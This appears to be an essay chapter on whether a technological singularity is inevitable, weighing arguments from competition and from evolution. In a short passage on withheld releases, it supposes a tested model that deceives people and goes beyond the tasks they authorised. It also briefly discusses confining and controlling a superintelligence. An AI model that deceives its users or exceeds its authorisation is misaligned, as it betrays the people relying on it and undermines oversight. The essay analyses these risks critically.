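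Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question with data on spending and staff at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite results from two versions of their model, both of which fit the data. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power in one version, but not in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

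Evidence from late 2026 strengthens both sides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, have driven the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing to train than outsiders had assumed. This supports the view that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, because software can improve very quickly without a matching increase in the size of training runs. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so finding better algorithms may take many chips even when using those algorithms doesn't.

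AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. It is harder to say how much this speeds up the research as a whole, and the impressions of the people involved are a poor guide. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

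Forecasters have nevertheless come to see an intelligence explosion as more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. Mathematics is an easier case than AI research, because a computer can check a proof almost at once, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. In a debate that Patel hosted two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

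An intelligence explosion is clearly more likely than it looked in 1998. The first premise, which More expected to come true "at some point", is now partly true, and the best estimates of r make acceleration plausible. But an explosion is still not inevitable, because r depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Whatever its value today, it could fall below 1 when the good ideas run short.

The loop also still depends on people's decisions. A chip that runs experiments for an AI researcher can't serve paying customers at the same time, so somebody has to decide how many chips to give the machines for improving their successors. Chalmers would count a refusal to provide them as a motivational defeater. In 2026 the managers of a few companies make that decision, each knowing that the others are making it too.

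## The argument from competition

Suppose one of those managers refused to give the machines any chips for improving their successors. The other companies would carry on, and the manager would have lost ground to them without preventing anything. The argument from competition generalises this thought. It doesn't need a law of evolution, and it works even if research keeps getting harder, provided the machine is possible and worth having:

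1. Advanced AI would give whoever had it a large economic or military advantage.
2. So if it is possible, several companies and governments will try to build it.
3. None of them can force all the others to stop.
4. They will not all agree to stop either.
5. So one of them will build it.

People who make the argument often skip the fourth step and go straight from the third to the conclusion. They need the fourth because rivals who can't force one another to stop might still agree to stop. Sam Altman left out both steps when, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, he told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) quotes the remark and replies that technology happens because people make it happen. That is true, but a determinist can accept it and still doubt that enough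 people would ever choose otherwise at the same time.

### Vinge on whether the singularity can be avoided

Vinge made the argument in 1993, in a section of his NASA paper headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" He accepted that the Singularity might not happen for technical reasons, but he thought progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and feared it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a law against thinking machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

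The claim about governments is oddly strong. If all of them are afraid, no government has a rival to race against, and some company or secret group would have to continue against the wishes of every state. That was easier to imagine in 1993, when Vinge thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers adjusting the program, than it is now, when training a leading model takes buildings full of specialised chips.

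Vinge also used competition to argue that nobody could make the machines safe. Eric Drexler had suggested confining a superintelligence and examining its results before using them, and Isaac Asimov's stories had robots with built-in laws. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would favour the dangerous kind. If he was right, the same competition that guarantees superintelligence will arrive also makes it more likely to be dangerous.

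He called the singularity "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible, but softened this by adding that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and argued that people are still free to choose the initial conditions, though he admitted that they may not know which nudge is the right one.

Vinge later put conditions on the arrival too. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the extropians' list in 1998, he called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality if our technical progress proceeds" for a few more years. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined elderly nerds in the care homes of 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity was. He still thought it the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, and in *The Technological Singularity*,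 Vinge (2010) kept to that view and to his original dates.

Vinge's main explanation for a failed singularity was that nobody would work out how to write the software. Large projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would then have no use for faster hardware, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would end even though physics allowed it to continue. If civilisation survived, it might settle into a long golden age, but he found repeated cycles of disaster and recovery much more plausible.

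People do not choose to do without superhuman machines in any of these futures. But the software story shows that competitors pay for the next advance only while they expect it to be worth something, a condition missing from the 1993 argument. If bigger systems stop being more useful, the same companies will compete by spending less on them.

### Ten developers

A simple calculation shows why stopping looks pointless to each competitor. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building a superintelligence within a decade. Each has a 70 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. The last column below assumes that each developer's chance of success stays the same from year to year and that the remaining developers keep trying after the decade ends.

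| Developers still working | Chance of at least one success in a decade | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 2.8 years |
| 9 | 96% | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 83% | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 30% | 28 years |
| 0 | 0% | Never |

A developer who withdraws alone lowers the chance by about one percentage point, but if all ten withdraw it falls to zero. The result is therefore nearly inevitable whatever any one developer chooses, although it depends entirely on what they choose together. A partial agreement does little to prevent the result, since the chance is still 83 per cent if five developers withdraw. It is more effective at delaying it, because the average wait doubles. Even a single withdrawal adds nearly four months.

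Real developers' chances aren't independent, since they use similar chips and read the same papers. At the opposite extreme, there is a 30 per cent chance that the problem can be solved this decade, and if it can, everyone who works on it will solve it. The chance that somebody succeeds is then only 30 per cent, but it stays the same if nine of the ten developers withdraw. When developers' chances are linked in this way, success is less certain and each withdrawal has even less effect. But followers also copy leaders. If the leader stops, the others have to find out for themselves what works, so its withdrawal could matter much more than it does in the table.

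Whether all ten would stop depends on what they think the race will lead to. In a simpler case, two developers each value winning the race at +10, losing it at −10 and leaving things as they are at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, but the first machine may also kill everyone, which each developer values at −100. This table gives one developer's average result for two levels of that risk.

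| Risk of disaster | Both stop | Only this developer builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +4.5 | −14.5 | −5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −20 |

When the risk is 5 per cent, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stop would need penalties, because each side gains by cheating. When the risk is 20 per cent, each developer builds if the other is building but prefers to stop if it knows the other has stopped. An agreement then mainly needs inspections that let each side see what the other is doing. With these numbers, the developers' incentives switch from the first pattern to the second at a risk of about 9 per cent.

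So competition makes the machine hard to avoid only if the competitors consider it fairly safe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everybody, including its makers, think nobody would gain by building it first. But agreement among the worried isn't enough to prevent it, because the least worried competitor can lead the others to build. A developer who puts the risk at 1 per cent will build anyway, and in the lower row a more frightened rival then does better by building too.

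### Selection and completion

Allan Dafoe described how competition might direct societies without anyone intending it, a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that adopt the more useful ones grow richer and win wars, while the rest lose territory or copy their rivals to avoid losing it. Eventually all surviving societies use these technologies, whatever their people would have preferred.

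Japan's rulers could neglect military technology as long as no better-armed power threatened them. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking and most foreign trade, and Japanese firearms hardly improved during more than two centuries of peace. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country had railways, factories and a modern navy.

Competition therefore supports a conditional claim, that societies will adopt a decisive technology as long as they have rivals who are free to adopt it. The pressure would be much weaker if all the rivals had agreed to a ban and could check that the others were keeping it. Competition also works slowly, through defeats and the fear of them. Over centuries it may make history look determined, but it is little help in predicting whether a few companies and two or three governments can restrain themselves for the next twenty years.

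In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) made a broader claim, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture, without mentioning rivals. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." will be obtained.

A capability is something that a technology lets people do, such as flying passengers across the Atlantic. Both airships and aeroplanes have provided that capability, so a ban on airships would not have kept people from having it. Bostrom accepted that funders can decide which capabilities come first. But the neglected ones get easier as knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort will be enough. AI fits this pattern well, because better algorithms keep making training more efficient. If governments banned training runs above a certain size, they would have to keep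 lowering the limit to block the same capabilities.

Bostrom explained two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that people never manage to develop it, however long they try. Or they might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind. The argument from competition is a reason to think such exceptions are rare, because only one competitor has to make the tiny effort required.

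But the conjecture has no date, so it would be true even if a ban delayed superintelligence until the year 5000. Bostrom added that people may obtain a capability and not use it, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Anyone who accepts his conjecture can consistently campaign for a ban lasting several lifetimes.

### "The future of AI is already written"

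The boldest recent statement of the argument comes from Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work and so has something to gain from the argument. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the move, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

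Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. They write about AI that fully replaces human workers and do not mention a singularity. But such AI would also take over AI research, so if they are right, people will build the machine on which the argument from self-improvement depends.

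Their case begins, like Heilbroner's, with inventions that several people made at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences so common that only the discoveries made once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add a modern case. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

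This is good evidence that single inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones in the 1870s. But it corresponds to the second row of the table of ten developers, where one person leaves and the rest carry on. All of these inventors were trying to succeed, and nobody was trying to stop them, so their success can't show what happens when everyone agrees not to try. The list also includes only inventions that somebody made, so it omits any technology that people could have developed in 1900 but never did.

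Later replies and defences often concern this difference between individuals and humanity as a whole. In *Human agency at stake*, a commenter who partly sides with Mechanize holds that the laws of economic development do not depend on which individuals are in power. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay ignores the possibility of humanity getting better at acting together. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation acting deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. Both can be right, since no individual matters much while competitors act separately, but that could change if they learned to act together. Coordination would have to improve quickly, though, if the machines are only a few years away.

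Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found people who, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although the two peoples had been separated for more than ten thousand years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

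Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* with examples of useful technologies that societies left largely unused or lost. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and the Maya built long, straight, paved roads but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs. He also cites Roman concrete, which builders lost for many centuries, and a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC that nobody matched for well over a thousand years.

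The wheel may be weaker evidence than Drago hopes. If carts were of little use on steep ground, the Aztecs were following their incentives, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The lost inventions are better evidence against a fixed order, because they show that a society can get far ahead of the usual sequence and then fall back. The sequence therefore depends on having people who teach the technique and customers who want it.

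A determinist might set all such cases aside because ancient societies were too different from ours. *No True Scotland*, from a series of essays on technological contingency and AI, considers the usual criteria for which civilisations count, such as monumental buildings or a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds that none gives a principled reason to exclude these cases. Barnett and colleagues would also find it hard to exclude them, because they use the Aztecs in their own argument. The essay does accept that recent societies may teach us more. The Aztecs could ignore the cart because no neighbour had one, whereas a large AI company today can read about a rival's success the same morning. This makes Dafoe's mechanism much stronger than it was in 1500.

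The rest of Mechanize's argument concerns incentives. A vacuum cleaner still needs a worker in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without workers. Mechanize concludes that firms that replace workers will outcompete firms that only assist them, and that nations that refuse advanced AI will fall far behind. Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for a long time, partly because workers who fear replacement will pay for them. But he concedes that this market depends on ordinary people having money to spend, so these tools may come too late to sell if machines take too many jobs first.

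### Changing the order

That concession makes the order of inventions important, an issue transhumanists addressed long before Mechanize existed. In a 2002 paper on risks to human survival, Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can still affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. His policy of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, come before engineered diseases.

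Suppose a superintelligence is ten years away and a reliable method of controlling it is fifteen. If twice as many people worked on control and finished in nine years, the superintelligence would still arrive in ten, but people would already have a reliable way to control it. Someone can therefore accept Vinge's claim about arrival and reject his pessimism about the outcome.

Drago's main evidence that people can do this is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades while coal was cheaper, which kept the industry going until it could compete. He also cites AI. OpenAI began as a non-profit backed by promised donations, and Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

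These cases show that people can speed up a technology, which is much easier than stopping one. A single rich government or donor can pay for a solar industry, but a ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate. Differential development therefore suits a competitive world better than prohibition, provided its supporters put most of their effort into speeding up protective technologies.

Protective technologies are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also turned clumsy text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which drew far more money into the race. Something similar could happen with any technique that makes AI more reliable.

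Barnett and colleagues would say the order is roughly fixed, but that may still leave room for a few years either way, which could decide whether the control method is ready. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist makes a similar point by noting that some of the stream's water stays frozen for a million years on its way to the sea. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and left a border that two nuclear powers still dispute. Speeding up an inevitable change also leaves society less time to prepare, so the writer thinks Mechanize should defend its hurry rather than treat it as inevitable.

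### Relinquish or capitulate

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought that changing the order would not be enough. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he called for relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing technologies that are too dangerous and even limit their search for some kinds of knowledge. He had genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in mind. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge plants, but he feared that with these new technologies "knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

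Joy argued for giving up certain technologies because a small group with the right knowledge could use them to cause a disaster. This is also the best reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, since inspectors would have to watch every small group. Kurzweil accepted giving up only particular dangerous applications, which he called fine-grained relinquishment, and worried that stopping whole fields would take a totalitarian state.

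Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, took a gloomier view and rejected the belief in progress that most transhumanists of the time held. Philippe Verdoux was a pen name of the philosopher Phil (now Émile) Torres, who later became a leading critic of transhumanism. Verdoux argued that for most of history since the start of farming, people had been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, and that technology had made extinction more likely. Verdoux contrasted the one or two kinds of risk to humanity's survival before 1945 with the 23 that Bostrom now listed.

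Yet Verdoux recommended the transhumanist programme anyway and called this position "rational capitulationism". The argument works by elimination:

1. Developing the new technologies will make it more likely that humanity destroys itself.
2. Every alternative on offer would make this more likely still.
3. So people who want to keep the danger as low as possible should develop the technologies.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Returning to hunting and gathering would starve most of the people now alive. Banning one field, such as genetic engineering, would drive it underground, where amateurs would be more dangerous than professionals in proper laboratories. Verdoux quoted the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared such a ban to the American prohibition of alcohol. Prohibition failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment needed for brewing were everywhere. Walker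 added that few countries would give up genetic engineering without assurances that all the others were doing the same. Verdoux also thought that people with enhanced minds might manage the dangers better than we can.

Vinge thought that refusing the technology was impossible, while Verdoux thought it was possible in places but would make things worse. Verdoux was comparing options, which makes sense only if people have a choice. A capitulationist could therefore come to support refusal if somebody found a safer way to do it.

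A safer way looks more feasible for AI than it did for genetic engineering, because Joy's description doesn't fit the machines that companies built. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that only a few factories can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so such a project is hard to hide. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2002, when he said that bans would be hardest to enforce on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large plants. But a finished model is a file that anyone can copy, and more efficient algorithms will make training cheaper. Both are reasons to think that a ban would be easiest to enforce early on.

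### Technologies that people tried to stop

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can do without a technology if they have good substitutes, as with nuclear power, or if its advantages would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. The table lists some of their cases and a few others.

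| Technology | Attempt to restrain it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned its export until 1843 | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports in the 1990s | The software spread over the internet |
| Nuclear power | The United States regulated it heavily | Construction nearly stopped, and utilities used other fuels |
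| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987 | Manufacturers found substitutes and almost eliminated them |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |
| Nuclear weapons | Most states signed a treaty against their spread | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, without inspections | Many states gave them up, but the Soviet Union secretly built more |

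The rule fits the first five rows quite well. Machinery and encryption were valuable and easy to copy, and the bans on them failed. People had other sources of electricity and other refrigerants. Cloning would give a government little advantage for at least twenty years, because the children would have to grow up first.

Nuclear weapons fit the argument from competition less well than the Mechanize essay implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but over sixty years later the number is nine. Sweden studied building a bomb but gave up the idea, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Some of the countries that abstained had American protection as a partial substitute. Even so, many governments that could have had the most powerful weapon in history decided against it.

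However, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years after the first bomb. For a singularity, the first machine matters most, and the history of the first bomb is more discouraging. American and British scientists raced to build it because they feared that Germany would do so first. By late 1944 they had good evidence that the Germans were nowhere near building one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason, but the others finished the bomb. A race can evidently continue after the rival has dropped out, because by then the project has money, staff and momentum.

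Biological weapons are the most instructive case, and they show that competitors sometimes overestimate what they will lose by stopping. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and the treaty followed three years later. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Given the upper row of the two-developer table, we would expect such cheating under an agreement with no inspections or penalties. But the Soviet Union gained nothing decisive from it, and the Americans did not restart their programme.

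Barnett and colleagues could reply that the Americans still had nuclear weapons, which were an adequate substitute. Drago complains that this kind of reply makes their position unfalsifiable, because whenever people forgo a technology, the determinist can decide that it wasn't decisive. The complaint is fair when they judge a technology after the fact. But they have also judged AI in advance, by predicting that nothing will prevent full automation. That prediction could prove wrong, although because it has no deadline, evidence against it can accumulate only very slowly.

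By their rule, advanced AI is a poor candidate for restraint, since its advantages could come quickly and nothing else provides them. The historical cases suggest that restraint also depends on how easily people can make or copy the technology in secret. Encryption software could cross a border on a disk, whereas enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. Training a leading AI model currently takes a large facility too, which makes a ban enforceable in principle, but the governments that would have to enforce it are also the ones that most want the advantage.

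A company might also hold back a single product. Suppose a leading AI developer tests a finished model, finds that it deceives people and goes beyond the tasks they have authorised, and decides not to release it. Some weeks later, the developer releases a better-behaved successor.

Vinge's argument gives little reason to expect this during a race, because he thought competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. But customers who let an AI agent send their email and spend their money don't want one that deceives them, so on this point competition partly favors safety. It may not do so when a model is dangerous in ways that its customers don't notice or mind.

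Even so, such a delay would be weak evidence that people could prevent a singularity. At best, the company would be like the one developer out of ten who steps aside, and it would do so for only a few weeks. Postponing a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own laboratories, where an intelligence explosion would begin. A competitor may well accept a short delay to fix a faulty model, but it would want to know that its rivals were doing the same before it gave up a working one for good.

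## The argument from evolution, and whether the end must be good

Vinge traced the singularity to human competitiveness, but other writers trace it much further back. In their view, the companies racing to build AI are only the latest participants in a process that began with the first atoms. That process leads to machines more intelligent than people about as reliably as an embryo grows into an animal. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

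1. Evolution has a direction, towards greater order and complexity.
2. Technology continues evolution by faster means.
3. The process leads to greater and greater intelligence.
4. So superhuman intelligence is evolution's next stage, and it will come.

Many who accept this add that the next stage will be better than the present one, a claim about the outcome that needs its own support.

### Six epochs and a cosmic embryo

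Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He thinks information is what evolves, and that each epoch uses the results of the previous one to store and process it in a new way.

| Epoch | What holds the information |
|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| Biology | DNA |
| Brains | Patterns of neurons |
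| Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the cosmos |

The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and rearranges matter into computers, which Kurzweil calls the "ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

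John Smart, an American futurist who founded a non-profit to study accelerating change, has a more detailed theory. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter for a NASA book, he borrows biology's distinction between evolutionary processes, which produce unpredictable variety, and developmental processes, which keep arriving at the same results. Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints and neural connections, but they look alike and mature at about the same rate. Smart proposes that the universe works in both ways. The details of life on another Earth would differ, but fast swimmers there would still be streamlined, because water would slow them down in the same way. He also cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who has documented how eyes, jointed limbs and tool use evolved independently in different groups of animals.

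If machine intelligence is developmental in this sense, chance affects who builds it and when, but not whether someone does. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, calls postbiological life "an inevitable development" on Earth-like planets everywhere. The theory improves on a bare appeal to destiny because it separates what should be fixed from what should vary. But it is very hard to test with only one inhabited planet to study. Smart describes the theory as speculative and distinguishes it from the established biology that inspired it.

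### Does evolution have a direction?

Kurzweil's main evidence that evolution has a direction is a graph called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots each major event in the history of life and technology by how long ago it happened and how long before the next one. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.

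That line has an odd consequence. Life began roughly four billion years ago, so the gap before complex cells was about half the time from the origin of life to the present. The personal computer was about 28 years old when Kurzweil's book came out, so the gap before the Web was also about half. If every gap is half of the time that remains, the next gap lasts seven years, the one after that three and a half, and so on:

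14 + 7 + 3½ + … = 28

The countdown therefore reaches zero in about 2005, the year of the book. Someone who chose events in the same way in 1905 would have found a countdown that ended in 1905. Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The likely explanation is that people divide recent history more finely. Hardly anyone listing the great events of the last four billion years would include two within fourteen years of each other unless they were recent.

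Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had picked his events to suit himself, and showed that fifteen lists from different sources give much the same line. But modern authors compiled all those lists, so the lists could share a bias towards recent events. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since human tools have changed far more in the last ten thousand years than in the hundred thousand before, but nobody can tell from the graph how much of it is real.

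The biologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how the most complex organisms could become more complex even if evolution favoured no direction. Life started out about as simple as it could be, so it had room to change only towards greater complexity. He compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to go one way as the other, but the drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall blocks the other side.

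If the pavement is very wide and each step is random, the drunk's average distance from the wall after n steps is about √(2n/π), which is about 8 steps after 100 and 80 after 10,000. When millions of species wander this way, a few end up far from the wall, while most stay near it, as bacteria have.

A determinist can partly accept this explanation. If life wanders at random for long enough, something very complex becomes likely even though nothing is aiming at it. But a random walk takes a hundred times as many steps to get ten times as far, so this kind of progress slows down, while Kurzweil's argument requires it to speed up.

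### Condorcet, Darwin and Huxley

Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists inherited their faith in progress from the Enlightenment, which had adapted the Christian expectation that history would end in the Kingdom of Heaven. His main example is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote his history of human progress while hiding from the revolutionary government. Condorcet divided history into ten stages and expected people to overcome oppression, ignorance and most disease. He thought the average lifespan might eventually have no limit that anyone could state. He wrote that progress might vary in speed but would never be reversed.

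Even Condorcet made an exception for a general cataclysm and for any change that deprived people of their present faculties or resources. His view is therefore closer to conditional inevitability than its reputation suggests.

Showing where a belief came from doesn't refute it, and Condorcet was right about a good deal. Life expectancy in France, for example, has risen from around 30 years in his day to more than 80. But he was convinced that progress was inevitable more than sixty years before Darwin published a theory of evolution, so the belief did not come from the science that its later defenders used to support it.

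Darwin did encourage them. Hughes quotes his reasoning in *On the Origin of Species* that because natural selection works for the good of each being, living things "will tend to progress towards perfection". He contrasts this with the view of Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather. The elder Huxley wrote in 1888 that evolution constantly remodels organisms to suit new conditions, and that those conditions decide whether the change is "upward or downward". Fish in dark caves have lost their eyes, for example, and tapeworms have no gut. Hughes concludes that humanity is on "a random walk through a mine field" and that its intelligence is an accident.

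Hughes is right that natural selection guarantees nothing, but "random walk" understates how often it produces the same solution. Smart suggested that long experiments on bacteria, such as those of the biologist Richard Lenski, could help settle how often this happens. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations from nearly identical *E. coli* and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, much as Smart would expect. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. The other eleven still couldn't do so tens of thousands of generations later. When Lenski's team revived frozen ancestors of the successful population, only those from its later history evolved the ability again, so it seems to have depended on earlier chance mutations.

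Evolution thus reliably produces improvements that are easy to reach, but an improvement that depends on several lucky steps can take a long time to appear, even if it is very valuable. Technological intelligence could be either kind.

### Is intelligence where it leads?

Eyes have evolved dozens of times on Earth, while a species that builds computers has evolved once in about four billion years. In a talk that the website Edge published in 2001, Kurzweil called the growth of intelligence part of "the destiny of evolution". But he also said that humans had become the first species able to create technology "by happenstance of evolution", and that there was no indication that this had happened anywhere else.

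He could reply that chance decided only which species got there first. He mentioned other toolmaking species that had died out. But if he meant extinct humans such as the Neanderthals, they inherited most of their abilities from ancestors they shared with us, so they don't count as independent cases.

Our own existence is also weak evidence that technological species are likely to evolve. Only a technological species can ask how likely such species are, so it will always find at least one on its own planet, whether the chance was one in two or one in a trillion.

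If intelligent machines do arise on every Earth-like planet, it is puzzling that astronomers haven't noticed any. Smart answers that advanced civilisations move into smaller and denser forms instead of spreading out, until they approach the conditions of a black hole. Kurzweil expects intelligence to fill the universe. Both men extend the same trend towards more computation in less space but predict opposite outcomes, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend determines what comes next.

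The claim that technology continues evolution is also weaker than it first appears. In a 2001 introduction to the singularity, Smart dismissed the usual limits to growth as irrelevant to information. He argued that information processing had always moved to new materials that needed less space, energy and time, from molecules to genes to neurons to machines. Each calculation now takes far less energy than it once did, but people do so many more that computing as a whole uses more energy than ever, and it can still run short of electricity.

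More importantly, the steps in this sequence have different causes. Brains spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas better chips spread because customers pay for them. Natural selection can't foresee a result and avoid it, but people sometimes can. To show that they won't, a determinist has to return to arguments about competition or the pressures that keep research going. The evolutionary story describes how people became able to build a superintelligence, but adds no further reason to think that they must.

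### A longing for the singularity

The dialogue between More and Kurzweil contains the clearest dispute about purpose in evolution. More warned that people are drawn to beliefs that promise salvation, and that the singularity could easily become a "Future Rapture". Kurzweil answered that the longing for salvation was not necessarily irrational: "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity." He suggested that religions might have hijacked the singularity, rather than the other way round.

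More asked who, in that case, had given people the inclination. Read naturally, Kurzweil's remark was teleological, meaning that it explained something by its purpose, and More saw no evidence that anybody had designed human beings for a purpose. His simpler explanation was that people want to understand and solve problems, and when they feel helpless, they like to think some higher power can do it for them. His examples of higher powers were a tax accountant, a car mechanic, the government and a god.

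Kurzweil agreed that people had evolved without a designer. He now described the longing as a "useful survival tool" for a species that can model and extend its own abilities. This answer is better because it doesn't assume a purpose. A wish to overcome human limits may have led our ancestors to improve their tools, and much the same wish may lead their descendants to build a superintelligence.

But it requires dropping the word "anticipate". Natural selection can favour a trait only for its effects at the time. A longing that helped people to survive fifty thousand years ago can't have spread because of machines that someone might build in 2045. At most, then, the longing is one of the causes of the singularity, and people would feel it just as strongly if the singularity never came. Kurzweil went on to say that humans are the part of evolution that "will lead the Universe" to turn its dumb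 matter into intelligence, which brings back the idea of destiny that More had questioned.

In the Edge talk, he also used evolution to say what people *ought* to want. He called the idea of stopping the process "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be". But even if evolution does have a direction, it doesn't follow that people ought to want what it leads to. Smallpox was a product of evolution too, and people were right to eradicate it. Huxley argued in an 1893 lecture that society makes moral progress by resisting the process that produced it.

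### "It happens to everyone"

The most extreme version of the evolutionary argument is Yudkowsky's claim, in Hanson's 1998 symposium, that every intelligent species that survives reaches a singularity. He asked whether the singularity could be avoided, answered "No", and presented it as the last stage of a life cycle that runs through savagery, civilisation and science: "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us." He allowed that about one species in a thousand might spend a long time on the threshold, but was sure that humans weren't one of them.

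He knew of no other technological species, so no observed cases supported this law. He more or less admitted this in a parenthesis, explaining that he wrote "facts" only because English had no word for an informed guess.

The same text also makes the singularity depend on people. "The Singularity is when we make it," Yudkowsky wrote. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. The singularity can be inevitable and still depend on people, for the reason Chrysippus gave about the patient and the doctor. If every species has members who want to build a superintelligence and keep trying, every species will get one *through* their efforts. But the law then depends on a claim about motives, that no species will ever have the will and the means to stop all of them.

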